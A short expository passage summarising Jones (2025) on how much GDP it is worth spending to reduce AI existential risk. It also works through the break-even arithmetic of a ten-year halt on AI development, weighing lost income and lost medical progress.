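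In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) also estimates how much it is worth paying to reduce the danger. By Jones's account, Americans in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger from AI is 1% over two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases Jones models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight.

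Suppose a ten-year halt costs each American about $9,000 in lost income. By the same valuation, the halt breaks even if it lowers each person's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by 0.09 percentage points. Lost medical progress could matter much more. About 0.9% of Americans die each year, so if AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, the halt would raise each person's chance of dying over the decade by about 0.9 points. To offset both losses, the halt would have to lower the risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by about one percentage point, which is a tenth of a 10% risk but nearly all of a 1% risk.
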